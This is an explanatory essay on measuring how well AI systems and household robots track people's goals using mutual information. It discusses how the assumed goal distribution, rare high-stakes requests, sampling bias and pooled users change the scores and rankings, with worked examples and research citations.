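A hypothetical block of ten flats has a robot in each. Nine owners make two requests a day, one for the kitchen and one for the lounge. The tenth makes eighteen requests a day, nine for each door. If the evaluator counts requests, each of the four jobs has a probability of 1/4, and Robots A and B both score 1.5 bits. If she gives each owner equal weight, the two rooms have probabilities of 0.45 each and the two doors 0.05 each. Robot A then scores 1.369 bits, but Robot B scores 0.569 because it tidies the kitchen whichever room its owner asks for. Counting requests suits an evaluator who wants to know how often the robots fail, and giving owners equal weight suits one who wants to know how many people the failures affect.

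For Claude, this choice changes how much weight each country gets. India ranks second in total use but 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026). An evaluator who counted conversations would give India the second-largest weight, but if she weighted all 116 countries equally, India's share would be under 1%. The distribution of goals would change too, because people in different places want different things. Anthropic found, for instance, that people in Brazil used Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average.

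The distribution also depends on what counts as one request. When people write a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the median session for the same task has one human prompt. Counting prompts would therefore give a typical chat user's blog post 13 times the weight of a typical Claude Code user's. Counting conversations avoids this, but it assumes that people keep the same goal throughout, and many writers change their minds after seeing a draft.

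The distribution also changes over time. Anthropic reports that personal use makes up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Suppose an assistant gives people what they want in 60% of personal conversations and 95% of others. It would then succeed in about 83% of all conversations on weekdays and 78% at weekends, even though the assistant stayed the same. The frequency of some goals varies much more. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

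The users themselves change over longer periods. Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO* cites estimates by the analytics firm Apptopia that Claude's share of daily users of AI apps rose from 1.4% at the start of the year to 14.9% in September. Most of the September users probably weren't using Claude in January, so a goal distribution estimated in January may describe them poorly.

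Usage records also leave out people who are affected by a system but don't use it. The owner's neighbour may care a lot whether the robot slams the back door at midnight, but he never sends it a request. An evaluator who wants to include him has to find out what he wants another way, and decide how much weight to give someone who makes no requests.

### Goals that people stop bringing

People who find that a system can't do something usually stop asking for it. Suppose Robot A's owners give up on the back door and Robot B's owners give up on the lounge, and each group divides its requests equally among the other three jobs. The evaluator can test both robots on either group's requests:

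| Source of requests | Score A | Score B | Attainment A | Attainment B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A's owners | 1.585 | 0.918 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Robot B's owners | 0.918 | 1.585 | 0.67 | 1 |

Each robot looks perfect when judged on its own owners' requests. Every owner may still want all four jobs done, but that no longer appears in the logs.

Something similar may be happening with Claude. For the June edition, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for other kinds of work, and notes that many respondents named judgement and management as abilities that AI lacks. If those managers would like help with management but don't expect good help, the 4% understates how many people have that goal. They may also simply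 prefer to do the managing themselves, and we can't tell from session counts which explanation is right.

The survey also probably misses the people Claude serves worst. Anthropic excluded respondents with fewer than five sessions during the study period to reduce sampling noise. This is reasonable for comparing patterns of use, but it excludes people who tried Claude twice and gave up.

What scientists do with Claude similarly differs from what they consider important. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that, in Anthropic's study of 207,049 research sessions, 33.7% of those in Claude and 48.1% of those in Claude Code were for data analysis. Anthropic estimates that this work takes up 27.6% of researchers' time, but the scientists it surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. A score based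 on session counts would give most weight to the help that scientists already get.

An evaluator can find some of the goals missing from a system's logs by collecting requests from people who use competing products, or by asking people what they would want from a system that worked. Answers to this hypothetical question are less reliable than actual requests.

### Rare requests with high stakes

Some goals are rare because people seldom need them. Suppose one request in a thousand is for the robot to call the fire brigade, and the rest are split equally among the four household jobs. A robot that does everything correctly scores 2.009 bits. A robot that does the four jobs correctly but tidies the kitchen when asked to call the fire brigade scores 2.000. Failing at every emergency lowers its score by 0.009 bits, or less than half a percent.

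Another robot always calls the fire brigade but tidies the kitchen one time in a hundred when its owner wants the lounge. This mistake lowers the score by 0.020 bits, more than twice the penalty for ignoring every fire. Attainment has the same fault, since it falls by 0.25 percentage points for the occasional wrong room and only 0.1 for the missed emergencies. If people reported a fire in only one request in a million, ignoring every fire would lower the score by about 0.00002 bits, far less than the error in any realistic measurement.

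Rare goals are also hard to count. If a goal occurs in one session in a million, a random sample of 207,049 sessions has an 81% chance of missing it. A larger sample would help, but the classifier's errors would remain. Suppose one conversation in a thousand concerns an emergency, and the classifier recognises 90% of these but also flags 1% of ordinary conversations. It will flag 1.09% of all conversations, about eleven times the true share, and only one in twelve flagged conversations will concern a real emergency. The evaluator can correct the share if she knows both error rates, but a small mistake in the 1% would make the corrected share wrong by more than the true share itself.

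Even with more accurate counting, fires would have little effect on the score despite their seriousness, because their true probability is small. It is safer to list the serious goals by hand, send the system many requests for each, and report the failure rates separately.

### Common requests and evenly sampled ones

Unusual combinations of ordinary goals can also get too little weight. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks drawn from chat logs and the internet favour common requests. For example, people often ask a language model to make a text more formal and longer, but rarely ask for one that is more formal and shorter. A model could do well on such a benchmark without being able to control the two qualities separately.

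To test this kind of control, which they call steerability, Chang and colleagues had models rewrite texts. They used fixed formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length, so every text was a point in a four-dimensional space. They chose each goal, another point in that space, by picking three of the text's four scores at random and changing each by between 0.1 and 0.7. They used 64 texts with 32 goals each, for a total of 2,048 requests. A template turned each goal into an instruction, such as a request to make the text slightly longer and much less formal. The steering error was the distance between the goal and the model's rewritten text.

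Llama-3.3-70B, the largest Llama model tested, had a median error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. In ordinary writing, text that is harder to read is usually also more formal. The error was 0.404 when the instruction changed reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it changed them in opposite directions, such as harder to read but less formal. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the study showed the same pattern. These models are now old, and newer ones may separate the two qualities better.

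Common requests could hide this weakness. As an extreme case, suppose there are four goals, which combine harder or easier with more or less formal. A model ignores what the user wants for formality, and instead makes its output more formal when the user wants it harder and less formal when the user wants it easier.

| Requests | H(G) | Score | Normalised | Attainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four combinations equally common | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
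| 95% ask for both to rise or both to fall | 1.29 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The score is 1 bit either way, but on the second set of requests the model appears to do nearly everything its users want. (Within each row, the two combinations that go together are equally common, as are the two that don't.)

Chang and colleagues found similar results whether they chose the texts to rewrite at random from their collection or so as to cover the space evenly. They did not compare goals from real chat logs with evenly sampled ones, so the evidence that the choice of goals matters is the gap between 0.404 and 0.535. How much the choice of goals would change a model's overall result depends on how often real users ask for the harder combinations.

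Sampling evenly also depends on a choice of scale. Chang and colleagues scaled each quality so that the range from 0 to 1 covered the middle 95% of 8,303 texts from news articles, novels, Reddit posts and television synopses. For length, 0 meant 78 words and 1 meant 1,509, which puts the midpoint at about 794 words. If they had used the logarithm of length, the midpoint would have been about 343 words, and even sampling would have produced many more short texts.

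The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to reduce its steering error on difficulty and formality. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. The model also stopped copying the original text, which it had done in 13.2% of cases before training. When it copied, it ignored the goal but caused no unwanted changes.

Chang and colleagues also measured side effects, the proportion of a model's changes that the user hadn't asked for. Before training, these averaged 0.216 for requests in which the two qualities moved together and 0.330 for requests in which they moved apart. Training reduced the gap from 0.114 to 0.005, which they interpret as better independent control. But the gap shrank mostly because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on the easier requests, those in which the qualities moved together. On the harder requests, side effects fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.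 An evaluator who weighted requests by how common they are would conclude from this measure that training had done harm.

### Pooling people who disagree

A usage count combines many people's goals into one distribution, which causes problems when a system treats that distribution as if it described one person. Suppose half of all owners want their homes at 18 degrees and half at 24, and a developer adjusts a thermostat using their ratings without recording who gave which. If each owner's rating falls with the square of the error, the average rating is highest at 21 degrees, which is three degrees away from what each owner wants. Even if the developer counted the goals perfectly, the thermostat has no information about whose home it is in, so its goal-tracking score is 0. Adding a dial would raise the score to 1 bit.

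Pooling can also make a system look more responsive than it is. Suppose the owners of half the flats in a large block mostly want rooms tidied, and the other owners mostly want doors locked. A robot that knows which kind of flat it is in, but never listens to its owner, gets credit on the pooled distribution for the same reason as the robot that read its owner's diary. It scores 0 within each kind of flat. An assistant that remembers its users' habits could get credit in the same way even if it ignores what they have just said. The evaluator can prevent this by calculating a separate score for each kind of user and averaging the results.

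If each flat has its own robot, the owners' different goals don't conflict. When people share an outcome, though, satisfying one person may mean disappointing another. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure this as the probability that two agents picked at random have incompatible goals. If all the goals exclude one another, n is the number of agents and n_g is the number with goal g, the probability is

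$$\frac{\sum_{g<g'} 2\,n_g\,n_{g'}}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose ten residents share a back door. Nine want it locked at night and one wants it open, so misalignment is 0.2. If the evaluator also counts five neighbours who use the door as a short cut and want it open, misalignment rises to 0.51. In simulations with 1,000 agents, Kierans and colleagues found that misalignment was highest when the agents were divided evenly among the goals. With k goals, this maximum approaches (k − 1)/k as the population grows. An even division therefore gives a system the most to track and also makes people most likely to disagree.

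The population in Kierans and colleagues' model can include AI systems as well as people, and in the basic version every agent is equally likely to be picked. If ninety robots that want the door locked joined the original ten residents, misalignment would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, even though one resident would still want it open. They discuss how to relax the assumption of equal selection, which an evaluator would need to do if her population included many copies of one AI system.

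Unlike mutual information, their model accounts for how much a goal matters. When they combine several areas of life, they multiply the chance of conflict in each area by the geometric mean of the two agents' concern about it, measured from 0 to 1. A disagreement about something that one person doesn't care about at all therefore adds nothing to the total.

### Imagining everyone who might send a message

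People with different goals sometimes send the same message. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, suggests that Claude imagine the whole range of people who might plausibly send the message in that context and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Because so many people write to Claude, its decisions are "more like *policies* than individual choices".

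The document gives the example of 1,000 users asking which common household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. A few may want to hurt someone, but most are probably curious or concerned about safety. The information is easy to find and useful to know, so Anthropic thinks Claude can probably explain which chemicals not to mix and why. It wants Claude to be more hesitant if a user asks for detailed instructions for making such gases.

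The relevant population is the people who send this particular message, so its wording affects the distribution over goals. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask about dangerous gases means harm, and that those people are 50 times as likely as the others to ask for detailed instructions. By Bayes' rule, about one in 21 of the people who ask for instructions means harm. These numbers are invented. Anthropic doesn't supply real ones for its example, so Claude has to rely on its own judgement about who sends which messages.

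The exercise also accounts for stakes. Anthropic says that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks are acceptable even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible damage is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. As a rough calculation, if one user in 1,000 is malicious, answering does more harm than good when the damage that user could do with the answer is more than 999 times the benefit to each of the others. If one in a million is malicious, the threshold is 999,999 times.

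A goal-tracking score can't help decide whether Claude should answer or refuse. If the message and its context are identical, Claude can't tell the senders apart, so its response can't depend on their goals, and the score among those senders is 0 either way. The score could rise if Claude asked a question that people with different goals would answer differently, although a malicious sender has a strong reason to lie.

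## Testing how much the score depends on the distribution

An evaluator will usually get different goal distributions from designers, usage records, training code and people's behaviour. She can start testing before she chooses among them, because only the response table requires experiments. She can measure the table once, then compute the score under every proposed distribution.

### One set of tests, many distributions

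The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the system each goal on the list the same number of times, and record the state it ends in.
2. For each goal, divide the number of times each state occurred by the number of trials. This gives an estimate of p(s|g), which is one row of the response table.
3. Choose a goal distribution, use it to average the rows into p(s), and compute the score.
4. Repeat step 3 for every other distribution of interest.

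Doctors have done something similar with diagnostic tests for decades. A test's response table has two rows, one for people who have the disease and one for people who don't. The test's sensitivity is the proportion of ill people who test positive, and its specificity is the proportion of healthy people who test negative. The prevalence of the disease takes the place of the goal distribution. Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti (2022), in *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement*, point out that sensitivity and specificity are enough to calculate the mutual information between disease and result for any given prevalence.

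*A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) gives an example from heart disease. During exercise, part of the electrocardiogram trace drops by at least a millimetre in 64.9% of people with significant coronary disease and in 14.8% of people without it. If half of the patients have the disease, these rates give 0.20 bits of information per test. If a tenth have it, the same rates give 0.08 bits, and we can calculate this second figure without testing more patients.

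Testing every goal equally often gives a more accurate estimate of the failure rate on rare goals than choosing goals by their believed probabilities. Suppose an evaluator has 400 trials and believes that only 1% of requests are for the back door. If she chose goals at random with their believed probabilities, she would test the back door about four times. A robot that failed at this job a quarter of the time would have a 32% chance of passing all four tests. If she divided the trials equally among four goals, she would test the back door 100 times, and her estimate of its failure rate would typically be off by about 4 percentage points instead of 22.

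The error from four trials has little effect on the attainment estimate as long as the back door keeps its probability of 1%. If she were sure of a lopsided distribution like this one, sampling in proportion to it would usually estimate attainment more precisely than testing each goal equally often. But if a colleague thinks that 40% of requests are for the back door, recomputing attainment with his distribution makes that error count 40 times as much. Equal testing protects her if she later finds out that her distribution was wrong.

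Recomputing works only if the response table stays the same when the distribution changes, and it might not. Suppose the robot whose microphone mistakes one door for the other 20% of the time now learns from its request log how often each door is requested. In a laboratory that tests both doors equally, it will learn to lock whichever door it hears, and will lock the right one 80% of the time. In a home where 90% of door requests are for the front, it will learn to lock the front door every time. The laboratory's table would then be wrong for that home, whatever probabilities the evaluator put into the formula. She would have to let the robot adapt to each distribution and measure a new table each time.

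### Where the two robots change places

Robot A gets the rooms right but always locks the front door. Robot B gets the doors right but always tidies the kitchen. Let m be the probability that the owner wants a room tidied, and suppose that the two rooms are equally likely, as are the two doors. Robot A then leaves the kitchen tidy with probability m/2, the lounge tidy with probability m/2 and the front door locked with probability 1 − m. Since neither robot behaves randomly, each one's score is the entropy of the state it leaves:

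$$I_A = h(m) + m, \qquad I_B = h(m) + 1 - m$$

Here h(m) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in bits about a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability m. Both robots always reveal whether the owner wanted a room or a door, so the observer learns h(m) bits from either one. Robot A also reveals which room she wanted. This adds 1 bit when she wanted a room, or m bits on average. Robot B's extra term comes from the doors in the same way.

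| m | H(G) | Score A | Score B | Normalised A | Normalised B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.469 | 0.569 | 1.369 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.469 | 1.369 | 0.569 | 0.93 | 0.39 |

The difference between the scores is 2m − 1, so the ranking flips at m = 0.5. Normalising can't prevent the flip, because it divides both scores by the same H(G). The top and bottom rows match the scores that followed the hints in the owner's diary.

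Normalising does help when an evaluator compares one robot's scores under different distributions. Robot A's score peaks at 1.585 bits when m = 2/3 and falls to 1.369 bits at m = 0.9, while its attainment rises from 0.83 to 0.95. The score falls because there is less to learn about the goal when nearly every request is for a room. The normalised score accounts for this and keeps rising.

The ranking also depends on how the probability is divided within each pair. If u is the kitchen's share of room requests and v is the front door's share of door requests, the difference becomes

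$$I_A - I_B = m\,h(u) - (1-m)\,h(v)$$

With m = 0.6 and even splits, Robot A leads by 0.2 bits. If nine in ten room requests are for the kitchen, Robot B leads by 0.12 bits, even though most requests are still for rooms. Robot B has few chances to go wrong when the owner rarely asks for any other room.

The same kind of crossing happens with medical tests. Casagrande and colleagues compare one test that detects half of the ill patients and never raises a false alarm with another that detects every ill patient but flags half of the healthy ones. The first test gives more information when prevalence is below 50%, and the second gives more when it is above. At a prevalence of 10%, the first gives 0.186 bits and the second gives 0.093.

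An evaluator who finds a crossing should publish it along with the scores. If everyone she consults thinks that rooms make up at least 60% of requests and that the splits are roughly even, their disagreement about the exact figure doesn't affect the choice of robot. If one designer says 90% and another says 10%, as in the earlier example, she has to resolve that disagreement before she can rank the robots.

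### How much a change in the probabilities can matter

With two pairs of goals, an evaluator can draw the scores as curves. A list of fifty goals has far too many possible distributions for that, so she needs to know which probabilities deserve the most attention. The score can be written as an average over goals:

$$I(G;S) = \sum_g p(g)\,D_g, \qquad D_g = \sum_s p(s \mid g)\,\log_2\frac{p(s \mid g)}{p(s)}$$

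D_g is the divergence of goal g. It measures how much the states that follow from this goal stand out from the average distribution of states. If she moves a small amount of probability ε from goal g to goal g′, the score changes by approximately

$$\Delta I \approx \varepsilon\,(D_{g'} - D_g)$$

This holds even though moving the probability also changes p(s), which appears inside every divergence. If p(s) changes by a small amount c(s) in each state, the effect on the score through p(s) is proportional to the sum of p(s) × c(s)/p(s), which is the sum of c(s). That sum is 0 because the probabilities of the states must still add up to 1.

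For Robot A with four equally likely jobs, the kitchen and the lounge each have a divergence of 2 bits and the doors each have 1. For Robot B, the kitchen and the lounge each have 1 and the doors each have 2. Moving 0.01 of probability from the back door to the kitchen should therefore raise Robot A's score by about 0.01 bits and lower Robot B's by the same amount, and the exact changes are +0.0096 and −0.0104. Moving 0.01 from the lounge to the kitchen makes almost no difference to Robot A, since the two divergences are equal. So an evaluator with limited time should ask her experts about goals whose divergences are far apart.

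The approximation fails when a goal that had probability 0 leads to a state that no other goal produces. The old p(s) is 0 for that state, so the divergence is infinite. This is one reason it is hard to treat leaving a goal off the list as a small error.

Larger changes need a different tool. For a fixed response table the score is concave in the goal distribution, which means that a mixture of two distributions scores at least as much as the average of their separate scores. (This is why averaging two designers' probabilities gave a higher score than averaging the scores themselves.) Suppose a new distribution q gives every goal at least a fraction k of its old probability under p. Then q is a mixture of p, with weight k, and some other distribution r, with weight 1 − k. Since the score under r can't be negative,

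$$I_q \;\ge\; k\,I_p + (1-k)\,I_r \;\ge\; k\,I_p$$

If a critic cuts some of the four household probabilities from 0.25 to 0.2 and raises others, k is 0.8, and both robots, which scored 1.5 bits, still score at least 1.2. The guarantee weakens quickly as the changes grow. If the critic cuts the doors to 0.05 each, k is 0.2 and the guarantee is 0.3 bits, while the true scores are 1.369 and 0.569. The result is most useful when a system scores 0 under a distribution that gives every goal some probability, because the system then scores 0 under every other distribution too. An evaluator who finds that a robot ignores its owner therefore doesn't need to worry about her choice of probabilities.

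She may also want to limit how much the score can change in either direction. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. With N goals and a fixed response table,

$$|I_p - I_q| \;\le\; h(\delta) + \delta\,\log_2(N-1)$$

To see why, split each distribution into the probability that the two share, 1 − δ, and the remaining δ, which they assign differently. By concavity, the lower score is at least 1 − δ times the score that the shared part would have alone. The higher score is at most that same amount plus two terms. The first is δ times the score of that distribution's remaining part, which covers at most N − 1 goals because at least one goal is more probable under the other distribution. The second is the information about whether a goal was drawn from the shared part or the remaining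 part, which is at most h(δ).

With four goals and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.37 bits. Moving 0.05 from the back door to the kitchen raises Robot A's score by only 0.04 bits, well below the limit, but some changes reach it exactly. Suppose a robot does every job perfectly and its designer is certain that the owner wants the kitchen tidied. The score is 0. If the designer then allows a 5% chance that she wants something else, divided equally among the other three jobs, the score rises to 0.37 bits. Scores are most sensitive when the distribution is close to certainty, and overconfident designers tend to choose distributions like that.

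*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives a more general limit that holds even if the response table changes along with the goal distribution. This limit applies to the joint probabilities of goals and states, and is 1.21 bits for four goals, four states and a distance of 0.05. An evaluator who knows that her table is fixed can therefore set a much lower limit.

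### Rankings that no distribution can reverse

Some comparisons come out the same way whatever the probabilities. Suppose an engineer reprograms Robot A so that it relies on its microphone and locks the right door 80% of the time. Suppose also that someone observing the repaired robot writes "front door locked" whenever either door is locked. Her notes would have the same probabilities as the states that Robot A leaves, so Robot A's table is a blurred copy of the repaired robot's. Blurring can't add information about the goal, so the repaired robot scores at least as high as Robot A under every distribution. With even splits, its lead is 0.25 bits at m = 0.1, 0.14 at m = 0.5 and 0.03 at m = 0.9.

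Statisticians call this relation the Blackwell order. One response table is Blackwell-inferior to another if someone could produce it by garbling the other's output, which means replacing each state with another according to fixed probabilities that don't depend on the goal. *Coding Theorems for Noisy Permutation Channels* (2020) states the theorem that one table is a garbled version of another exactly when it never supports better decisions, for any prior and any loss function. An evaluator can test for the relation by using linear programming to check whether suitable replacement probabilities exist.

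A relation weaker than the Blackwell order is enough to fix the ranking of scores for every distribution. *Comparison of Channels* (2016) describes an ordering that Körner and Marton introduced, in which one channel is *more capable* than another if its mutual information is at least as high for every distribution over inputs. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, note that a Blackwell-inferior channel is always less capable, but the converse does not hold.

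Robots A and B have no order of either kind, since each scores higher under some distributions. *A Quantitative Version of More Capable Channel Comparison* (2024) measures how far a pair is from being ordered. The measure, η, is the smallest number of bits that must be added to the first channel's score to make it at least as high as the second's under every distribution. For the repaired robot against Robot A, η is 0. For Robot A against Robot B, it is 1 bit, because if the owner only ever wants a door locked, and wants each door half the time, Robot A scores 0 and Robot B scores 1. For Robot B against Robot A, it is also 1 bit. An evaluator who found an η of 0.02 bits could reasonably treat the ranking as settled, even though some distribution would reverse it.

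Medical data show that the two orderings can differ. Casagrande and colleagues studied three radiologists who used magnetic resonance images to judge whether prostate cancer had spread beyond the prostate. At every prevalence, the third radiologist's judgments had the highest mutual information with the true state of the disease, and the second's had the lowest. Yet on the published (rounded) rates, no radiologist's table is a garbled version of another's, so for any two of them, each is the better adviser for some decisions.

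Suppose that 200 patients come for surgery, half of them with cancer that has spread, and that missing a spread cancer is twice as bad as a false alarm. The costs if the surgeon follows each radiologist are:

| Radiologist | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.62 | 0.82 | 38 | 18 | 94 |
| Second | 0.67 | 0.73 | 33 | 27 | 93 |
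| Third | 0.58 | 0.88 | 42 | 12 | 96 |

Treating every patient as if the cancer had spread would give a loss of 100, so the surgeon does better by listening to any of the three. But those with higher scores lead to larger losses. *Orders between channels and implications for partial information decomposition* (2023) makes the general point that a more capable channel guarantees more information about the input but not better decisions. If an evaluator shows that one system is more capable than another, their ranking by score no longer depends on the goal distribution, but she still has to ask how much each goal matters.

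Even the Blackwell order doesn't guarantee that owners get what they want more often. Suppose half of all requests are for rooms, divided equally among them, and 90% of door requests are for the front. Robot A, which always locks the front door, has an attainment of 0.95. The repaired robot gets 20% of the requests for each door wrong, so its attainment is 0.90, although its score is higher (1.55 bits against 1.5). Blackwell's guarantee applies to someone who can look at the state and then choose what to do. An observer of the repaired robot could guess "front door" whenever it locks a door and do as well as Robot A. The owner can't do this, because the locked door is the final result.

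### Too few trials

So far the response tables have been exact. In practice, an evaluator estimates p(s|g) from a limited number of trials. The simplest way to estimate the score is to treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, but this estimate is usually too high.

Neuroscientists know this problem well because they measure how much information a neuron's response carries about a stimulus. *Temporal coding of echo spectral shape in the bat auditory cortex* explains it with the example of a neuron that fires at random regardless of the stimulus. Its true response probabilities are the same for all stimuli, so the mutual information is 0. In a small sample, though, some responses happen to follow some stimuli more often than others, and the formula counts these coincidences as information.

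Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the approximate size of the error. With N goals, M states and n trials in total, the simple estimate is too high on average by

$$\frac{(N-1)(M-1)}{2n\,\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

Suppose a robot ignores its owner and puts the house into one of ten states at random, and an evaluator tests it ten times on each of ten goals. Its true score is 0, but the formula predicts that she will measure about 0.58 bits. A direct calculation gives a higher average, about 0.70 bits, because the formula is a first approximation that works best with many trials.

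The bias also depends on how the robot behaves. If the robot always tidied the kitchen instead, every trial would end in the same state and the estimate would be exactly 0. Both robots ignore their owner, but the erratic one appears to follow her wishes a little. Robots A and B never behave randomly, so the evaluator would get their rows right with one trial per goal. A small number of trials therefore favours an erratic system over a reliable one.

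The obvious remedy is to subtract the predicted bias. In the ten-goal example, this would leave an average error of about 0.12 bits. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tested this correction on estimates for neural networks. When the samples filled the table well, the correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between training runs. In sparse tables it averaged 3.739 bits, and some corrected values were as low as −3.169, even though mutual information cannot be negative. An evaluator can at least recognize a negative value as an error. The paper found that other standard corrections fail in sparse tables without any such warning sign.

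Bâ's formula assumes that the trials are a random sample from the distribution being studied, which isn't true if the evaluator tests every goal equally and then applies other probabilities. For a system that ignores its goals, with n₀ trials per goal, the same kind of approximation gives a bias of

$$\frac{(M-1)\left(1-\sum_g p(g)^2\right)}{2n_0\,\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

With equal probabilities, this is the same as Bâ's figure. If one of the ten goals has probability 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, the bias falls to 0.11 bits. But H(G) also falls, to 0.72 bits, so a robot that ignores its owner would still appear to have a normalised score of about 0.15.

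Shuffling avoids the need for a formula. The evaluator randomly reassigns the goals among her recorded trials, which breaks any real connection between goals and states, and recomputes the score. Any score that remains must come from chance. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* did this 100 times for each measurement of neural activity and subtracted the result. This correction helps most when the true mutual information is low, and slightly underestimates it when it is high. The evaluator can repeat the procedure with the same trials under each goal distribution.

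Running more trials is better than applying any correction. According to *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus*, how well a correction works depends mainly on the number of trials per stimulus divided by the number of possible responses. The median ratio in that paper's recordings was 18.75, compared with 1 in the ten-goal example. To reach 18.75, the evaluator would need about 188 trials per goal, or 1,880 in total, which would reduce the predicted bias to 0.03 bits. If she sampled goals by their probabilities instead of giving each the same number of trials, a goal with a probability of 0.01 would get only about 19 of the 1,880, and its row of the table would be as unreliable as before.

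She can also improve the ratio by recording fewer distinct states, but this may hide real differences. In Benish's comparison, recording the exercise electrocardiogram only as positive or negative, instead of in six categories, loses about a third of the information at most prevalences.

### A guaranteed minimum from success rates

An evaluator who can't afford thousands of trials may be able to avoid estimating the full response table. The minimum that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derived for overlapping goals needs only the attainment and the average number of listed goals that each run satisfies. Suppose there are four equally likely goals, the system achieves the intended goal in 90% of runs, and every run satisfies exactly one goal on the list. A run would satisfy a randomly chosen goal a quarter of the time, so the score is at least

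$$0.9\,\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.25} + 0.1\,\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.75} \approx 1.37\ \text{bits}$$

The proof uses only one fact about each run, whether it satisfied the intended goal. Discarding the other details can't increase the mutual information, so the information established from this fact alone is a minimum for the full score. The evaluator then estimates two averages instead of a table with a hundred entries, so random variation adds much less false information. For the robot that picks one of ten states at random, assuming that each state satisfies one goal, the estimated minimum after 100 trials would average about 0.007 bits, compared with 0.70 for the simple estimate of the score.

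The calculation above works only if the goals are equally likely. Suppose 90% of requests are for the kitchen, the other three jobs share the remaining 10%, and a robot tidies the kitchen every time. Its attainment is 0.9 and each run satisfies one of the four goals, so the calculation would again give a minimum of 1.37 bits. But the robot's score is 0, because it ignores its owner's requests. A score of 1.37 bits is also impossible here, since the score can't exceed H(G), which is only 0.63 bits. The calculation fails because it uses 25% as the success rate of a robot that ignores requests, and this robot succeeds 90% of the time.

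An evaluator can adapt the method to unequal probabilities. She replaces the 25% with the probability that a run satisfies a goal drawn independently from her own distribution. For the robot that only tidies the kitchen, that probability is 0.9, and the minimum falls to 0, as it should. The proof still holds, but she now needs to know how often runs satisfy each goal, not just how many goals they satisfy on average.

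This matters most when an evaluator monitors a deployed system through its logs. In a laboratory, she can make the goals equally likely by testing them equally often. Users don't divide their requests so evenly. The evaluator could weight the logged runs so that each goal counts equally, but if only four of 400 runs were for the back door, those four would then get a quarter of the weight in the measured success rate.

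## Scoring without choosing a single distribution

An evaluator who has measured a response table could try to report a number that doesn't depend on anyone's goal distribution. The obvious candidates are the lowest and highest scores the table can produce.

The lowest score is useless, because every system scores 0 when the distribution puts all its probability on a single goal. Dividing by H(G) doesn't fix this. Robot A always locks the front door, so its normalised score is 0 if its owner only asks for doors to be locked. Robot B always tidies the kitchen, so its normalised score is 0 if its owner only asks for rooms to be tidied. The repaired robot locks the right door 80% of the time, but if 99% of requests are for the front door and 1% for the back, its normalised score is 0.15, and this falls towards 0 as the 1% shrinks. Three very different robots therefore have the same lowest score.

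### The highest score

The highest score over all distributions is the capacity of the response table:

$$C = \max_{p(g)} I(G;S)$$

A distribution reaches this maximum when every goal with positive probability has the same divergence, as defined in the previous section, and no goal with probability 0 has a higher one. Otherwise, moving probability to a goal with a higher divergence would raise the score. Since the score is the average of the divergences, the capacity equals the value shared by the goals with positive probability. *Entropy production in communication channels* (2023) derives this with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard method for maximising something when the probabilities must add up to 1.

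The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum by shifting probability towards goals with high divergences:

1. Start with any distribution that gives every goal some probability.
2. Compute the divergence D_g of each goal.
3. Multiply each probability p(g) by 2 to the power D_g, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the largest divergence is close to the score.

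The stopping rule works because the capacity always lies between the score and the largest divergence. For example, suppose a robot always locks the front door when asked to, but when asked to lock the back door, it does so only half the time and otherwise locks the front door.

| Round | Probability of the back door | Score | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.415 |
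| 1 | 0.464 | 0.317 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.320 | 0.359 |
| Limit | 0.4 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

One round is enough for Robot A. With four equally likely jobs, each room has a divergence of 2 bits and each door 1 bit, so step 3 multiplies the rooms' probabilities by 4 and the doors' by 2. After rescaling, each room has a probability of 1/3 and each door 1/6. The three states in which Robot A can leave the house are now equally likely, and every divergence is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Robot B reaches the same figure with the rooms and doors exchanged. Capacity is therefore the same for both robots and doesn't show which goals each one confuses. Robot C, which does every job wrongly, also has the full capacity of 2 bits.

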